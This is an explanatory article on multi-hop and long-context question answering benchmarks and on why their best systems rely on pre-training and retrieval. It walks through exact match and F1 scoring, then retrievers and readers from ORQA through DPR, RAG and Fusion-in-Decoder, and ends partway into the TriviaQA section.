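# Multi-hop and long-context question answering benchmarks, and why their strongest systems rely on pre-training and retrieval

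## What the five benchmarks ask and the objection to them

A question answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, used to score and compare systems. Five benchmarks that appeared between 2017 and 2019 became common tests of whether a system can answer from a long text, or from several texts at once: TriviaQA, WikiHop, NarrativeQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They were a reaction to easier benchmarks. In SQuAD, the best known of these, each question concerns one short Wikipedia paragraph, and a system could score well by matching the question against a single sentence. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) cites an experiment in which simply marking every word of the text that also occurs in the question raised a simple model's accuracy by 27.9% in relative terms.

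Researchers still use these sets heavily. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed language models that run their own searches and found that researchers evaluate them almost exclusively on six question sets, including HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

### Multi-hop, open-domain, closed-book

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more places in the text. A simple example from the HotpotQA website is "In which city was Facebook launched?" According to one Wikipedia page, Mark Zuckerberg and his co-founders launched it from Harvard, and according to another, Harvard is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Facebook's own page had neither fact when the HotpotQA team checked. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) call Harvard the bridge entity in *HotpotQA*. The question never mentions it, but a reader has to identify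 it to know which second page to look for.

An open-domain question comes with no document. The system has to answer from a whole corpus such as Wikipedia or, in the closed-book case, only from what it learned in training.

These labels describe different things, and all of them can apply to one question. The Facebook question is multi-hop because of where the facts are located, open-domain if the pages aren't provided, and closed-book if a model answers "Cambridge" without consulting any text. In the closed-book case, the two hops may never happen, because the model may have seen the whole fact in one sentence during training.

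### The five benchmarks side by side

The benchmarks differ most in whether the question or the text came first. HotpotQA's question writers worked from two paragraphs in front of them. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) showed its question writers only a plot summary, not the book or film script. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) and Google's *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) use questions that people had asked before anyone looked for a text to answer them. WikiHop has no human-written questions, only database facts with one part missing, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?). The order matters because a person who writes a question while looking at a paragraph tends to borrow its words, which lets a system find the answer by matching words.

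The table gives lengths in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Four of them are medians from *Big Bird* (2020), a paper on a model for long inputs. The NarrativeQA figures are averages from the NarrativeQA paper.

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Text supplied | Typical length | Form of answer | Skill its authors name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | Trivia and quiz-league websites | Wikipedia articles or web pages from an automatic search | 4,900 (Wikipedia version) | Short phrase, in 93% of a sample a Wikipedia title | Handling complex questions whose wording differs from the text; reasoning across sentences |
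| WikiHop (2017) | Database facts with one slot empty | Opening paragraphs of about 14 Wikipedia articles | 1,541 | Choice among about 20 candidates | Seeking and combining evidence across documents |
| NarrativeQA (2017) | Crowd workers with a plot summary | The summary, or the full book or script | 659 (summary); 62,528 (full story) | Free text, about five words | Integrating information across a full document |
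| HotpotQA (2018) | Crowd workers with two Wikipedia paragraphs | Ten paragraphs, or the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles | 1,227 (ten paragraphs) | Phrase from the text or yes/no, plus the supporting sentences | Multi-hop reasoning that the system can explain |
| Natural Questions (2019) | Queries to Google search | One whole Wikipedia page | 3,258 | A paragraph and a short answer, or "no answer" | Understanding language well enough to judge whether a page answers a real query |

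Of the five teams, only Kočiský and colleagues set out mainly to test the reading of very long texts. Those who later used the other benchmarks to test this were mostly builders of long-input models. *LongT5* (2021), which presents one such model, uses Natural Questions and TriviaQA as benchmarks that require long-context understanding.

The length of these inputs depends on which version of the dataset a paper uses. The median TriviaQA input in *LongT5* is 45,011 tokens, nine times the figure in *Big Bird*, and the longest is over a million. *LongT5* uses a version with 87,622 training questions, while *Big Bird* uses the 61,888 that have Wikipedia evidence. A longer input does not make a question harder if the fact needed to answer it is still in one sentence near the top.

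### Exact match and F1

Most of these benchmarks score an answer by comparing strings. Exact match gives 1 if the system's answer is identical to a reference answer, usually after lower-casing both and dropping articles and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the system produced:

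F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a sample of 100 errors by their best baseline, Joshi and colleagues found 12 partly correct answers, such as a mismatch between "Napoleonic" and "Napoleonic Wars". If the first is the system's answer and the second is the reference, precision is 1 because every word in the answer is right, and recall is 0.5 because the answer contains one of the two reference words. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. Exact match is therefore somewhat harsh, but TriviaQA softens it by accepting the alternative names that Wikipedia records for an entity.

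HotpotQA also requires a system to name the sentences that support its answer, and it scores those sentences. Yang and colleagues compute a joint F1 from the product of the answer and supporting-sentence precisions and the product of the two recalls. If the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the supporting sentences have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, each has an F1 of 0.67 but the joint F1 is 0.5. WikiHop uses only accuracy, the share of correct choices. NarrativeQA's free-form answers rarely match word for word, so the benchmark uses Bleu, Meteor and Rouge-L, measures from translation and summarisation research that reward overlapping words and word sequences.

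Apart from HotpotQA's evidence scores, none of these measures depends on how the system reached its answer. "Cambridge" gets full credit whether the system followed the chain through Harvard, remembered the answer or guessed.

### Supplied documents and searched ones

The same benchmark names refer to two different tasks. In one, the system reads documents supplied with the question, and in the other it must first find the relevant documents in a corpus of millions.

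HotpotQA has two official settings. In the distractor setting, each question comes with two gold paragraphs, which contain the evidence, and eight distractors, which look similar but lack it. In the full wiki setting, the system gets the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million. Yang and colleagues ran the same reading model in both settings, and its answer F1 fell from 59.0 to 34.4. A HotpotQA score is therefore hard to interpret unless the setting is reported with it.

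Natural Questions and TriviaQA began as reading tasks with documents attached, but other researchers later removed the documents and kept the questions. The survey by Tang and colleagues classifies both as retrieve-then-answer tasks.

NarrativeQA falls between the two. The book comes with the question, but Kočiský and colleagues judged the full-story task intractable for the neural models of the time without modification. *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021) describes cutting each book into 200-token pieces, from a few hundred to thousands per book, and searching them as a small corpus. Whether a document is read whole or searched thus depends partly on the context window, the largest amount of text a model can take as input at once.

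### Retriever and reader

In the standard design for the search task, a retriever picks a few passages from the collection for each question, and a reader produces the answer from them. DrQA, which Danqi Chen and colleagues published in 2017, is an early version with a neural reader. Its retriever ranked Wikipedia articles by tf-idf, an old search formula that counts how often the question's terms (here, words and word pairs) occur in a text and gives rare terms more weight. A neural network then read the top articles and marked the stretch of text most likely to be the answer.

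The HotpotQA baseline first uses an index to narrow the five million paragraphs to at most 5,000 that share terms with the question. It then ranks those by tf-idf over word pairs and keeps ten. The reader receives only those ten, so it cannot use a needed paragraph that ranked eleventh. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) follows the same outline with a language model as the reader, and Tang and colleagues still treat the single pass of retrieving and then reading as the baseline that more elaborate systems depart from.

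Researchers score the retriever separately with recall at k, the share of questions for which the needed passage is among the first k results. This overstates performance on multi-hop questions, which need more than one passage. If a retriever finds each of two needed passages 80% of the time, and the two successes are independent, it finds both only 64% of the time. The rate can be even lower for bridge questions, because the question may share hardly any words with the second passage.

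### The 2020 objection

The Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, compares every token of its input with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the input's length. By 2020, researchers had developed many more efficient variants, and they often used question answering to show that these could handle long inputs. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a separate test for such models. It briefly explains why the existing evaluations were unsatisfactory, citing all five benchmarks and objecting that the systems that do well on such tasks tend to be "highly engineered, computationally expensive systems that require pre-training and a separate retrieval model".

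Pre-training, which means training on large amounts of general text before any training on the task itself, is central to their complaint. Elsewhere in the paper they argue that many authors conflate the merits of a new architecture with the benefits of pre-training. A pre-trained model with a good retriever may do well on Natural Questions even if its architecture doesn't help it handle long inputs.

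The passage on question answering is four sentences long and contains no experiment. The two systems it cites as evidence, from Lee and colleagues in 2019 and Guu and colleagues in 2020, both answer open-domain questions by searching Wikipedia. Such systems almost have to use a retriever, because no model in 2020 could read all of Wikipedia at once. The claim fits less well when the documents come with the question, which is the setting where builders of long-input models mostly worked. The model in *Big Bird* reads up to 4,096 tokens at a time and has no separate retriever, yet it took first place on Natural Questions paragraph selection (F1 77.8), on TriviaQA (92.4 on the questions with human-checked evidence) and on WikiHop (82.3% accuracy).

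The rest of the objection still holds. The Big Bird model started from RoBERTa, which was already pre-trained, and was then pre-trained further on books, news, stories and Wikipedia. The Big Bird paper notes that many systems on these leaderboards are highly engineered, and that the other top entries for Natural Questions were ensembles, which combine several models into one system.

The same paper also has a comparison more relevant to length. On the development sets, the better of two mid-sized Big Bird variants beat a RoBERTa of similar size, whose pre-training used inputs of only 512 tokens, by 2.2 points of answer F1 on HotpotQA, 5.2 on TriviaQA and 3.5 points of accuracy on WikiHop. Big Bird's extra pre-training probably accounts for some of these gains. RoBERTa already scored above 72 on all three benchmarks, so most of the score did not depend on longer inputs.

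### Three sources of a right answer

The objection mixes together several things that a short formula can keep apart. Let r be the chance that the needed evidence is in the model's input, a the accuracy when it is there, and g the accuracy when it is not. Then

score = r·a + (1 − r)·g

Suppose r = 0.6, a = 0.9 and g = 0.3. Questions with the evidence present contribute 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, those without it contribute 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the score is 0.66.

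Retrieval determines r, and reading determines most of a. The value of g comes mainly from knowledge acquired in training, with smaller contributions from lucky guesses and from shortcuts, which are regularities in the data that give the right answer without the reasoning the benchmark is meant to test. A change in any one of the three can change the score. Raising r to 0.9 with the same reader brings the score to 0.84, and doubling g to 0.6 with the original retrieval and reading brings it to 0.78. Either change would appear on a leaderboard as progress in question answering, though neither involves better use of a long text.

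Memory also hides inside a, because a model that knows the answer will usually still give it when the evidence is on the page. Rearranging the formula brings this out:

score = g + r·(a − g)

In the example, memory accounts for 0.30 of the 0.66 and the evidence adds 0.36. This assumes that the model is about as likely to know the answer when its retriever fails as when it succeeds. That is doubtful, since obscure subjects are probably harder both to find and to remember.

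Tang and colleagues recommend running the same system three times to separate the parts: closed-book, with retrieved passages and with gold passages. Scores of 0.30, 0.66 and 0.90 would give r = 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6 in the formula. Tang and colleagues add that even a correct answer with gold evidence may come from memory. A stricter check is to remove the evidence, or replace it with a contradictory passage, and see whether the answer changes.

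The formula's main weakness is that a is not constant. WikiHop supplies all the documents, so r is close to 1 by design, and Welbl and colleagues could vary the rest of the input. They replaced the candidate answers with random placeholders, which stops a model from relying on familiar names, and tested BiDAF, a neural reader of the time. It chose correctly 81.2% of the time when given only the documents on the path to the answer, and 54.5% when given the full set, including distractors. Part of that gap arises because the shorter input mentions few rival candidates, which makes wrong answers easier to eliminate. Even so, a retriever evidently helps in two ways, by putting the evidence in and by keeping other text out. Long-context reading, which places all the available text in the model's input, loses the second benefit. It sets r to 1, so the score depends entirely on whether a stays high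 as the input grows.

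## Natural Questions: from reading one page to searching Wikipedia

Natural Questions comes in two versions that share the same questions. In the original version, the system receives a whole Wikipedia page and has to find the answer on it or determine that the page has none. In the open version, the system receives no page and has to search all of Wikipedia or rely on what it learned in training. In the formula above, the page version mostly measures a, the accuracy of reading, while the score on the open version depends on r, a and g together. Both systems that Tay and colleagues cited in their objection were tested on the open version.

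### Real queries, one page each

Kwiatkowski and colleagues began with queries that people had typed into Google. They showed an annotator each query with a Wikipedia page from its top five search results. The annotator marked a long answer, usually the paragraph that answered the query, and then a short answer, such as a name or date from that passage, or a yes or no. If the page had no answer, the annotator marked the question as null. Some questions have a long answer but no short one, because no single phrase in the paragraph is enough.

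The public data has 307,373 training questions with one annotation each and 7,830 development questions with five each. Annotators found a long answer for only 49% of the questions and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. Even a system that reads well will therefore be wrong about half the time if it always gives a long answer.

Natural Questions computes F1 over questions rather than words. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it gets right. A question counts as answerable if at least two of the five annotators marked an answer.

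Annotators often disagree on these judgments. To measure how much, Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate the same 302 questions. Pooling many annotators' judgments gave an F1 of 87 on long answers and 76 on short ones, which the team treats as the human upper bound. A single annotator reached about 73 and 57. Big Bird's 77.8 on paragraph selection falls between the single-annotator and pooled scores for long answers, although the human figures come from a small sample.

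Pre-training mattered on this version from the start. BERT is a Transformer that Google pre-trained on books and Wikipedia by hiding words and having the model predict them. In *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019) fine-tuned BERT, or trained it further on the task itself. This closed 30% of the gap between the original baselines and the human upper bound on long answers, and 50% on short answers. The model needed no retriever because Google's search engine had already found the page.

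### What changes without the page

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) introduced the open version of Natural Questions in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They kept only questions with a short answer, dropped answers longer than five tokens and removed the Wikipedia page supplied with each question. This left 79,168 questions for training and 8,757 for development, together less than a third of the original training set. The 3,610 test questions come from the original development set because the official test answers are secret. A typical question is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", with the answer "Zone Improvement Plan". Systems are scored by exact match with any reference answer.

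These changes removed two of the original skills. Every question now has an answer, so a system no longer has to judge whether a page contains one, and it no longer has to pick out a paragraph. The changes also made the search much larger. Lee and colleagues cut Wikipedia into about 13 million blocks of up to 288 tokens, each with more than 2,000 phrases that could be the answer. System builders can choose the source of evidence, so a closed-book model can take part. A model that remembers many facts but can't read a long page could do well on the open version. It would fail the original, which requires it to point to a paragraph.

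### ORQA: pre-training the retriever

Before 2019, most open-domain systems searched with tf-idf or BM25, a refinement of it. Both match words, but a question and the passage that answers it may use different words. One example in a later paper is "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", where the useful passage calls Sauron a villain.

Lee and colleagues' system, ORQA, replaces word matching with dense retrieval. One BERT model turns the question into a vector of 128 numbers, and another does the same for each block. The retrieval score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of their position-by-position products. A third BERT model reads the five highest-scoring blocks and scores each phrase as a possible answer. ORQA outputs the phrase with the highest sum of retrieval score and reading score.

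This kind of retriever is hard to train from questions and answers alone. At first it fetches blocks more or less at random, so the blocks passed to the reader almost never contain the answer and there is almost nothing to learn from. When the answer string does appear, it may be there by accident. For example, the answer to "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?" is "seven", but Wikipedia also mentions Alabama as one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods.

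Lee and colleagues solved this with a pre-training exercise called the inverse cloze task. They took a random sentence out of a passage and trained the retriever to pick the passage it came from among the others in the batch, the group of examples processed in one training step. In their example, the passage is about zebras, but the removed sentence, which compares their speed with that of horses, calls them only "they", so matching words isn't enough. In 10% of cases they left the sentence in its passage so that the retriever would also learn that shared words are a useful clue. Exact match on the development set was almost 10 points lower when they always removed the sentence. It was 6 points lower, and nearly the same as BM25's, when they never removed it.

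With the same reader, ORQA's learned retriever scored 33.3 on the test set and BM25 scored 26.5. Retrieving with vectors from ELMo, an earlier pre-trained language model, scored only 4.7. General pre-training alone was evidently not enough, and the retriever also needed training on a task that resembled search.

ORQA did worse than BM25 on some datasets, scoring 45.0 against 47.1 on TriviaQA and 20.2 against 33.2 on an open version of SQuAD. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who wrote those questions already knew the answers, so they included many specific hints that help a keyword search. People searching Google don't know the answer and give fewer clues.

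### REALM: pre-training retriever and reader together

In ORQA, the retriever and the reader learn together only from the question data. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) moved this joint training into pre-training. REALM does the same fill-in-the-blank exercise as BERT, but it first retrieves passages that might help. For example, a passage that mentions the pyramidion is useful for filling in "the ___ at the top of the pyramid".

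If x is the sentence with a gap, y the missing word and z a retrieved passage, REALM's probability for the word is

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) · p(y|z,x)

where the sum runs over the passages, p(z|x) comes from the retriever and p(y|z,x) from the reader. No one has to label which passage is right. Training changes a passage's retrieval score by an amount proportional to

[p(y|z,x) / p(y|x) − 1] · p(z|x)

so a passage that predicts the word better than average moves up, and a worse one moves down. Suppose the retriever gives two passages a probability of 0.5 each, and the reader predicts the right word with probability 0.8 from the first and 0.2 from the second. The average is 0.5. The first passage gets (1.6 − 1) × 0.5 = +0.3 and the second gets −0.3.

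REALM's passage vectors go out of date as the model learns, so a second job rebuilt the whole index about every 500 steps. Rebuilding it 30 times less often reduced exact match on the development set from 38.2 to 28.7, which is below ORQA's score. Hiding names and dates during pre-training, which usually require knowledge of the world to fill in, gave 38.2, while hiding random words gave 32.3. The pre-training used 64 of Google's machine-learning chips and started from ORQA's inverse cloze exercise.

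On the test set, REALM scored 40.4, reading five passages like ORQA. Guu and colleagues kept ORQA's fine-tuning set-up and training data, so the 7.1-point gain comes from pre-training. They also worked out which component benefited, by resetting either the retriever or the reader to its state before REALM's pre-training and then fine-tuning as usual:

| Retriever | Reader | Exact match (development set) | Recall at 5 before fine-tuning |
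|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM | ORQA | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| ORQA | REALM | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| ORQA | ORQA | 31.3 | 13.9 |

The better retriever alone adds 6.1 of the 6.9 points, and the better reader alone adds 4.0, so the two gains overlap. Pre-training helped here mainly by improving the search for evidence. With the better retriever already in place, the better reader added only 0.8 points.

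The recall column understates how well the systems retrieve after fine-tuning. ORQA can only copy answers from the passages it retrieves, so it could not answer 31.3% of questions correctly if those passages contained the answer for only 13.9%. Fine-tuning must have more than doubled its recall.

### Dense Passage Retrieval: two encoders and a batch of negatives

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, asked whether the special pre-training was necessary. Their system, DPR, fine-tunes two ordinary BERT models directly on pairs of a question and a passage that answers it. As in ORQA, one encoder handles questions and the other passages, and the similarity is an inner product:

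sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

DPR's two encoders process questions and passages separately. This limits what the system can compare, but it lets DPR compute the vectors for all 21 million 100-word passages in advance. When a question arrives, the system only has to encode it and find the nearest stored vectors.

In training, each question q has one positive passage p⁺, which answers it, and several negative passages, which don't. The loss is

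L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻)) ]

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is small when the positive passage has most of the probability.

Take the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* and three passages. Suppose the question's vector is (1, 2).

- Passage A describes the villain Sauron and has the vector (1, 1.5), so its score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.
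- Passage B is about making the films and never mentions Sauron. Its vector is (2, 0.5) and its score is 3.
- Passage C is about the birthplace of the 8th Dalai Lama. Its vector is (1, 0) and its score is 1.

The exponentials are e⁴ ≈ 54.6, e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, which add up to 77.4. The probability for A is 54.6 / 77.4 ≈ 0.71, and the loss is −ln 0.71 ≈ 0.35. Training raises A's score and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, 0.26 for B and 0.04 for C. Most of the reduction goes to B, the passage that looks right but isn't. Without B, the probability of A would already be 0.95 and the loss 0.05, so the model would learn little from this question.

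Passage C needs no extra encoding because it is the positive passage of another question in the same batch. Researchers call such passages in-batch negatives. With 128 questions in a batch, the system encodes 128 questions and 128 passages and gets 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs to learn from. Passage B is a hard negative, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that doesn't contain the answer.

Karpukhin and colleagues compared ways of choosing negative passages on the development set. Recall at 20 was 63.1% with seven negatives per question taken from the whole training set. Taking the seven from the same batch raised it to 69.1%, and a larger batch with 127 negatives raised it to 73.0%. Adding one BM25 passage per question raised it to 78.0%, and adding a second did not help.

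On the test set, DPR's recall was 78.4% at 20 passages and 85.4% at 100, compared with 59.1% and 73.7% for BM25. A retriever trained on only 1,000 questions already beat BM25. In these figures, a passage counts as a success if it contains the answer string, even by coincidence.

DPR's reader, another BERT model, scored 41.5 exact match with DPR's passages and 32.6 with BM25's. It worked best with 50 passages but still scored 40.8 with ten. Training the retriever and reader jointly, as ORQA does, gave 39.8, slightly worse than the simpler method of training them separately.

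Karpukhin and colleagues concluded that additional pre-training may not be necessary, since DPR beat REALM by 1.1 points without it. The evidence is rather weak. DPR read ten times as many passages as REALM, and on 3,610 questions a score near 41 has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, reports that researchers who later tuned REALM more thoroughly found that its fine-tuning had been insufficient. DPR also still depends on BERT's pre-training. It did show that labelled question-passage pairs can replace much of REALM's compute-intensive pre-training, and that the labels don't have to be very good. Replacing the human-marked passages with the top BM25 passage that contains the answer lowered recall by only about one point.

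DPR does not beat BM25 on every kind of text either. On SQuAD, DPR had lower recall than BM25, for much the same reason as ORQA. Tang and colleagues mention a study of retrieval for language modelling in which BM25 did better than three popular dense retrievers.

### RAG: generating the answer

ORQA, REALM and DPR copy their answers from a passage. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) combined DPR's retriever with BART, a pre-trained model that writes text, and coined the name retrieval-augmented generation for this design. BART reads the question with one passage at a time, and the system weights BART's output probabilities by the retriever's probabilities and adds them up, as REALM does. Fine-tuning updates BART and the question encoder, but the passage vectors stay fixed.

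RAG scored 44.5 with 50 passages. A variant that can draw on a different passage for each word of the answer scored 44.1 with 15 passages. On the development set, the main version scored 44.0, compared with 41.2 when the retriever was frozen during fine-tuning and 31.8 when BM25 replaced it. The choice of retriever affected the score much more than fine-tuning it did.

Because RAG writes its answers, it can be right even when no retrieved passage contains the answer. Lewis and colleagues found that it was right in 11.8% of such cases, where a system that copies answers from passages would score zero. This directly measures g, the accuracy without evidence, although some passages may have held useful clues. DPR's recall suggests that the answer is missing from the 50 passages for 15% to 20% of questions, so these cases add only about two points to overall accuracy.

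Another of their experiments measures how much RAG relies on the passages it retrieves. They asked it to name 82 world leaders whose positions had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With Wikipedia from 2016, it answered correctly for about 70% of the 2016 leaders, and with Wikipedia from 2018, for about 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the years didn't match, accuracy was 12% or less. Changing the text changed the answers, so RAG was mostly using the passages here, not what it had learned in training. BART has only about 400 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so a larger model might rely more on what it learned.

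### Fusion-in-Decoder: a hundred passages at once

RAG's generator never processes two passages together. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) changed this with Fusion-in-Decoder, which uses T5, a pre-trained encoder-decoder model. The encoder processes each passage separately, paired with the question. The decoder then writes the answer while attending to the encoded forms of all 100 passages.

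This limits the computation, because the encoder's work grows only in proportion to the number of passages. The model with 770 million parameters scored 51.4 on the test set, and the one with 220 million scored 48.2. Going from 10 to 100 passages added 3.5 points on Natural Questions, while most copying systems peaked at 10 to 20 passages. The number of passages used in training also had to match the number used in testing. When given 100 passages, a model trained on 100 scored 46.5 on the development set, while one trained on only five scored 37.8.

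Fusion-in-Decoder's input can be as long as 25,000 tokens (100 passages of up to 250 tokens each), which is more than the longest input in Long Range Arena. But its encoder never compares text across passages, and *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) notes that the order of the passages makes no difference to the prediction. The system is good at picking an answer from many short texts, but its encoder cannot follow an argument from one passage to the next. ORQA, REALM, DPR and RAG process even less text at once. The best scores on the open version of Natural Questions therefore came from models whose readers compared at most a few hundred tokens with one another, which supports Tay and colleagues' doubt that such scores show long-context ability.

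### What retrieval and pre-training each added

The main results side by side show how the passages and scores grew:

| System | Pre-trained starting point | Passages read | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORQA (2019) | BERT plus inverse cloze task | 5 | 13.9% at 5, before fine-tuning | 33.3 |
| REALM (2020) | As ORQA, plus word prediction with retrieval | 5 | 38.5% at 5, before fine-tuning | 40.4 |
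| DPR (2020) | BERT | 50 | 78.4% at 20, 85.4% at 100 | 41.5 |
| RAG (2020) | DPR's retriever and BART | 50 | Close to DPR's | 44.5 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder (2020) | DPR's retriever and T5 | 100 | DPR's | 51.4 |

The recall figures for ORQA and REALM come from the development set and aren't comparable with DPR's.

The clearest evidence on retrieval comes from T5, because researchers tested it with and without passages. A closed-book T5, which gets no passages, scored 28.9 at about the same size as the larger Fusion-in-Decoder model. Fusion-in-Decoder, which gives T5 retrieved passages, scored 44.1 with passages from BM25 and 51.4 with passages from DPR, a learned retriever. Making the closed-book model 15 times larger, at 11 billion parameters, raised its score only to 36.6, even with extra pre-training on names and dates.

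The effect of pre-training is harder to isolate, because all five systems start from a pre-trained model and none of the papers reports a version whose reader learned from scratch. The ablations, which vary the amount and kind of pre-training, show that it mattered a great deal for the retriever. With the right pre-training task, ORQA went from worse than BM25 to clearly better. The closed-book T5 results show that a model can also answer questions directly from what it learned in pre-training.

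Fusion-in-Decoder's 100 passages contained the answer string for 85.4% of questions. If it answered about 12% of the rest correctly, as RAG did, then by the formula from the previous section its accuracy with the answer present was about (51.4 − 1.7) / 85.4 ≈ 58%. The remaining 42% includes reading errors and questions whose passages contain the right string by accident, but many of these misses are due to problems with the reference answers.

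### Ambiguous questions and missing answers

Exact match assumes that each question has one answer, or at most a short list of equivalent ones. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) re-annotated 14,042 questions from the open version, looking for every plausible answer, and found that over half were ambiguous, often because they could refer to more than one event or entity. In the Alabama question, for example, "seven" is right for congressional districts, but the question could also be about school districts, and a system that gave their number would get no credit.

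One proposed task for ambiguous questions is to give every plausible answer, along with a rewritten question that fits each one. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) proposes asking the user instead, and provides 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for each. Asking is more practical for a search assistant, but it can't correct the scores on a benchmark with no user to ask.

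Some ambiguity is visible in a question's wording, as in "Who won?", and some can be noticed only with background knowledge. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates the two. The Alabama question seems to be the second kind, since only someone who knows that the state has several kinds of district would notice the problem. A better-informed model might therefore find more possible answers and match the reference less often.

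Even an unambiguous question can have correct answers missing from the reference list, because annotators marked phrases on one page, so the list often lacks other wordings. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo and colleagues graded answers to a sample of the open questions by hand. Every system they tested did better than its exact match score suggested. More than half of the failures under string matching were answers that meant the same as a reference.

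The size of the correction varied a lot between systems. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered without retrieved text, gained nearly 60 points with no example questions in its prompt, because its answers were longer than those in the reference list. That put it level with the best existing systems. With a few examples in the prompt, it became the best system on the benchmark.

Exact match had understated the accuracy of a closed-book model that could do as well as systems that search all of Wikipedia. This weakens the case for retrieval on these questions, though it doesn't show that InstructGPT could answer a question about a fact it had never learned. Some of its advantage may come from familiarity, since test questions sometimes resemble questions that were already public. Researchers have studied this problem on TriviaQA as well.

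Score differences between systems are also less certain than they look. Kedia, Zaidi and Lee (2022), in *FiE*, let a system that copies its answers from passages share information between those passages. It beat the previous best by 2.5 points of exact match with a quarter of the parameters. A gain like this is meaningful when both systems write similar short answers, but much less so when one copies phrases and the other writes sentences.

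### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 and 2020 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the questions and methods are still in use. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists Natural Questions among the datasets for knowledge-intensive tasks, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites REALM and its successors as evidence that a model with access to an external text collection needs to store less knowledge in its own parameters. The comparison between Fusion-in-Decoder and the 11-billion-parameter T5 had already shown this trade-off.

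In DPR, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder, the designer fixes one search per question. Tang and colleagues describe newer agents in which the language model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. Natural Questions does little to test these choices, since most of its questions need only one fact. Researchers also use its questions to test whether a long-context model can find an answer at different positions in its input.

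It is harder to tell how much a system relies on memory when it can skip the search. One method that Tang and colleagues describe asks the model whether it knows the answer and retrieves only if it doesn't, but they warn that models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly. On an old benchmark with well-known facts, skipping the search often won't lower the score, so a good score may come from memory or retrieval.

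The reference answers can also go out of date. The standard corpus is a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, and Lewis and colleagues found 82 leaders who changed within two years. A model with current knowledge can now be marked wrong for correctly naming who holds an office or a record.

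## TriviaQA: questions a model can answer from memory

The original TriviaQA benchmark gives a model documents to read, so it tests reading and mostly measures a in the formula. The closed-book version provides no documents, so it tests memory and measures g, the accuracy without evidence.

### Questions first, documents afterwards

Joshi and colleagues took question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They sent each question to Bing without its answer and downloaded the top ten pages, leaving out the trivia sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its address. They also added the Wikipedia pages of the people, places and things that the question mentions. They kept only the documents that contained the answer, which left 95,956 questions and about 660,000 documents averaging 2,895 words.

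For most of these documents, nobody checked whether they answer their questions. The training data relies on distant supervision, which here assumes that a document supports the answer if it contains the answer string. This assumption can be wrong, as when the answer "seven" appears in a passage about Alabama's food tax instead of its districts.

To find out how often the assumption holds, the team asked an annotator to answer 986 questions using the Wikipedia documents and 1,345 using the web documents. The annotator got 79.6% and 75.3% right. The correctly answered questions and their documents became the verified subset, which has just under 2,000 question-document pairs.

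Even a verified question may need very little text, because the annotator only had to find the minimal facts that settle the answer. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement of Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City, but a single sentence saying that Brigham Young founded Salt Lake City is enough to answer it.

The original baselines scored far below the human figure of 79.7%. On the Wikipedia test set, BiDAF got 40.3% exact match, a classifier that ranked Wikipedia titles found in the documents got 22.5%, and picking a random entity got 12.7%. BiDAF had scored 68% on SQuAD, so TriviaQA was harder for it.

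### How much of a document the early systems read

BiDAF was designed for single paragraphs, so Joshi and colleagues gave it only the first 800 words of each document. For 82.8% of the Wikipedia test questions, the answer still appeared in the shortened text. They also examined 100 of BiDAF's errors. In 15 the cut had removed the answer, and in 29 the document worded the fact differently from the question.

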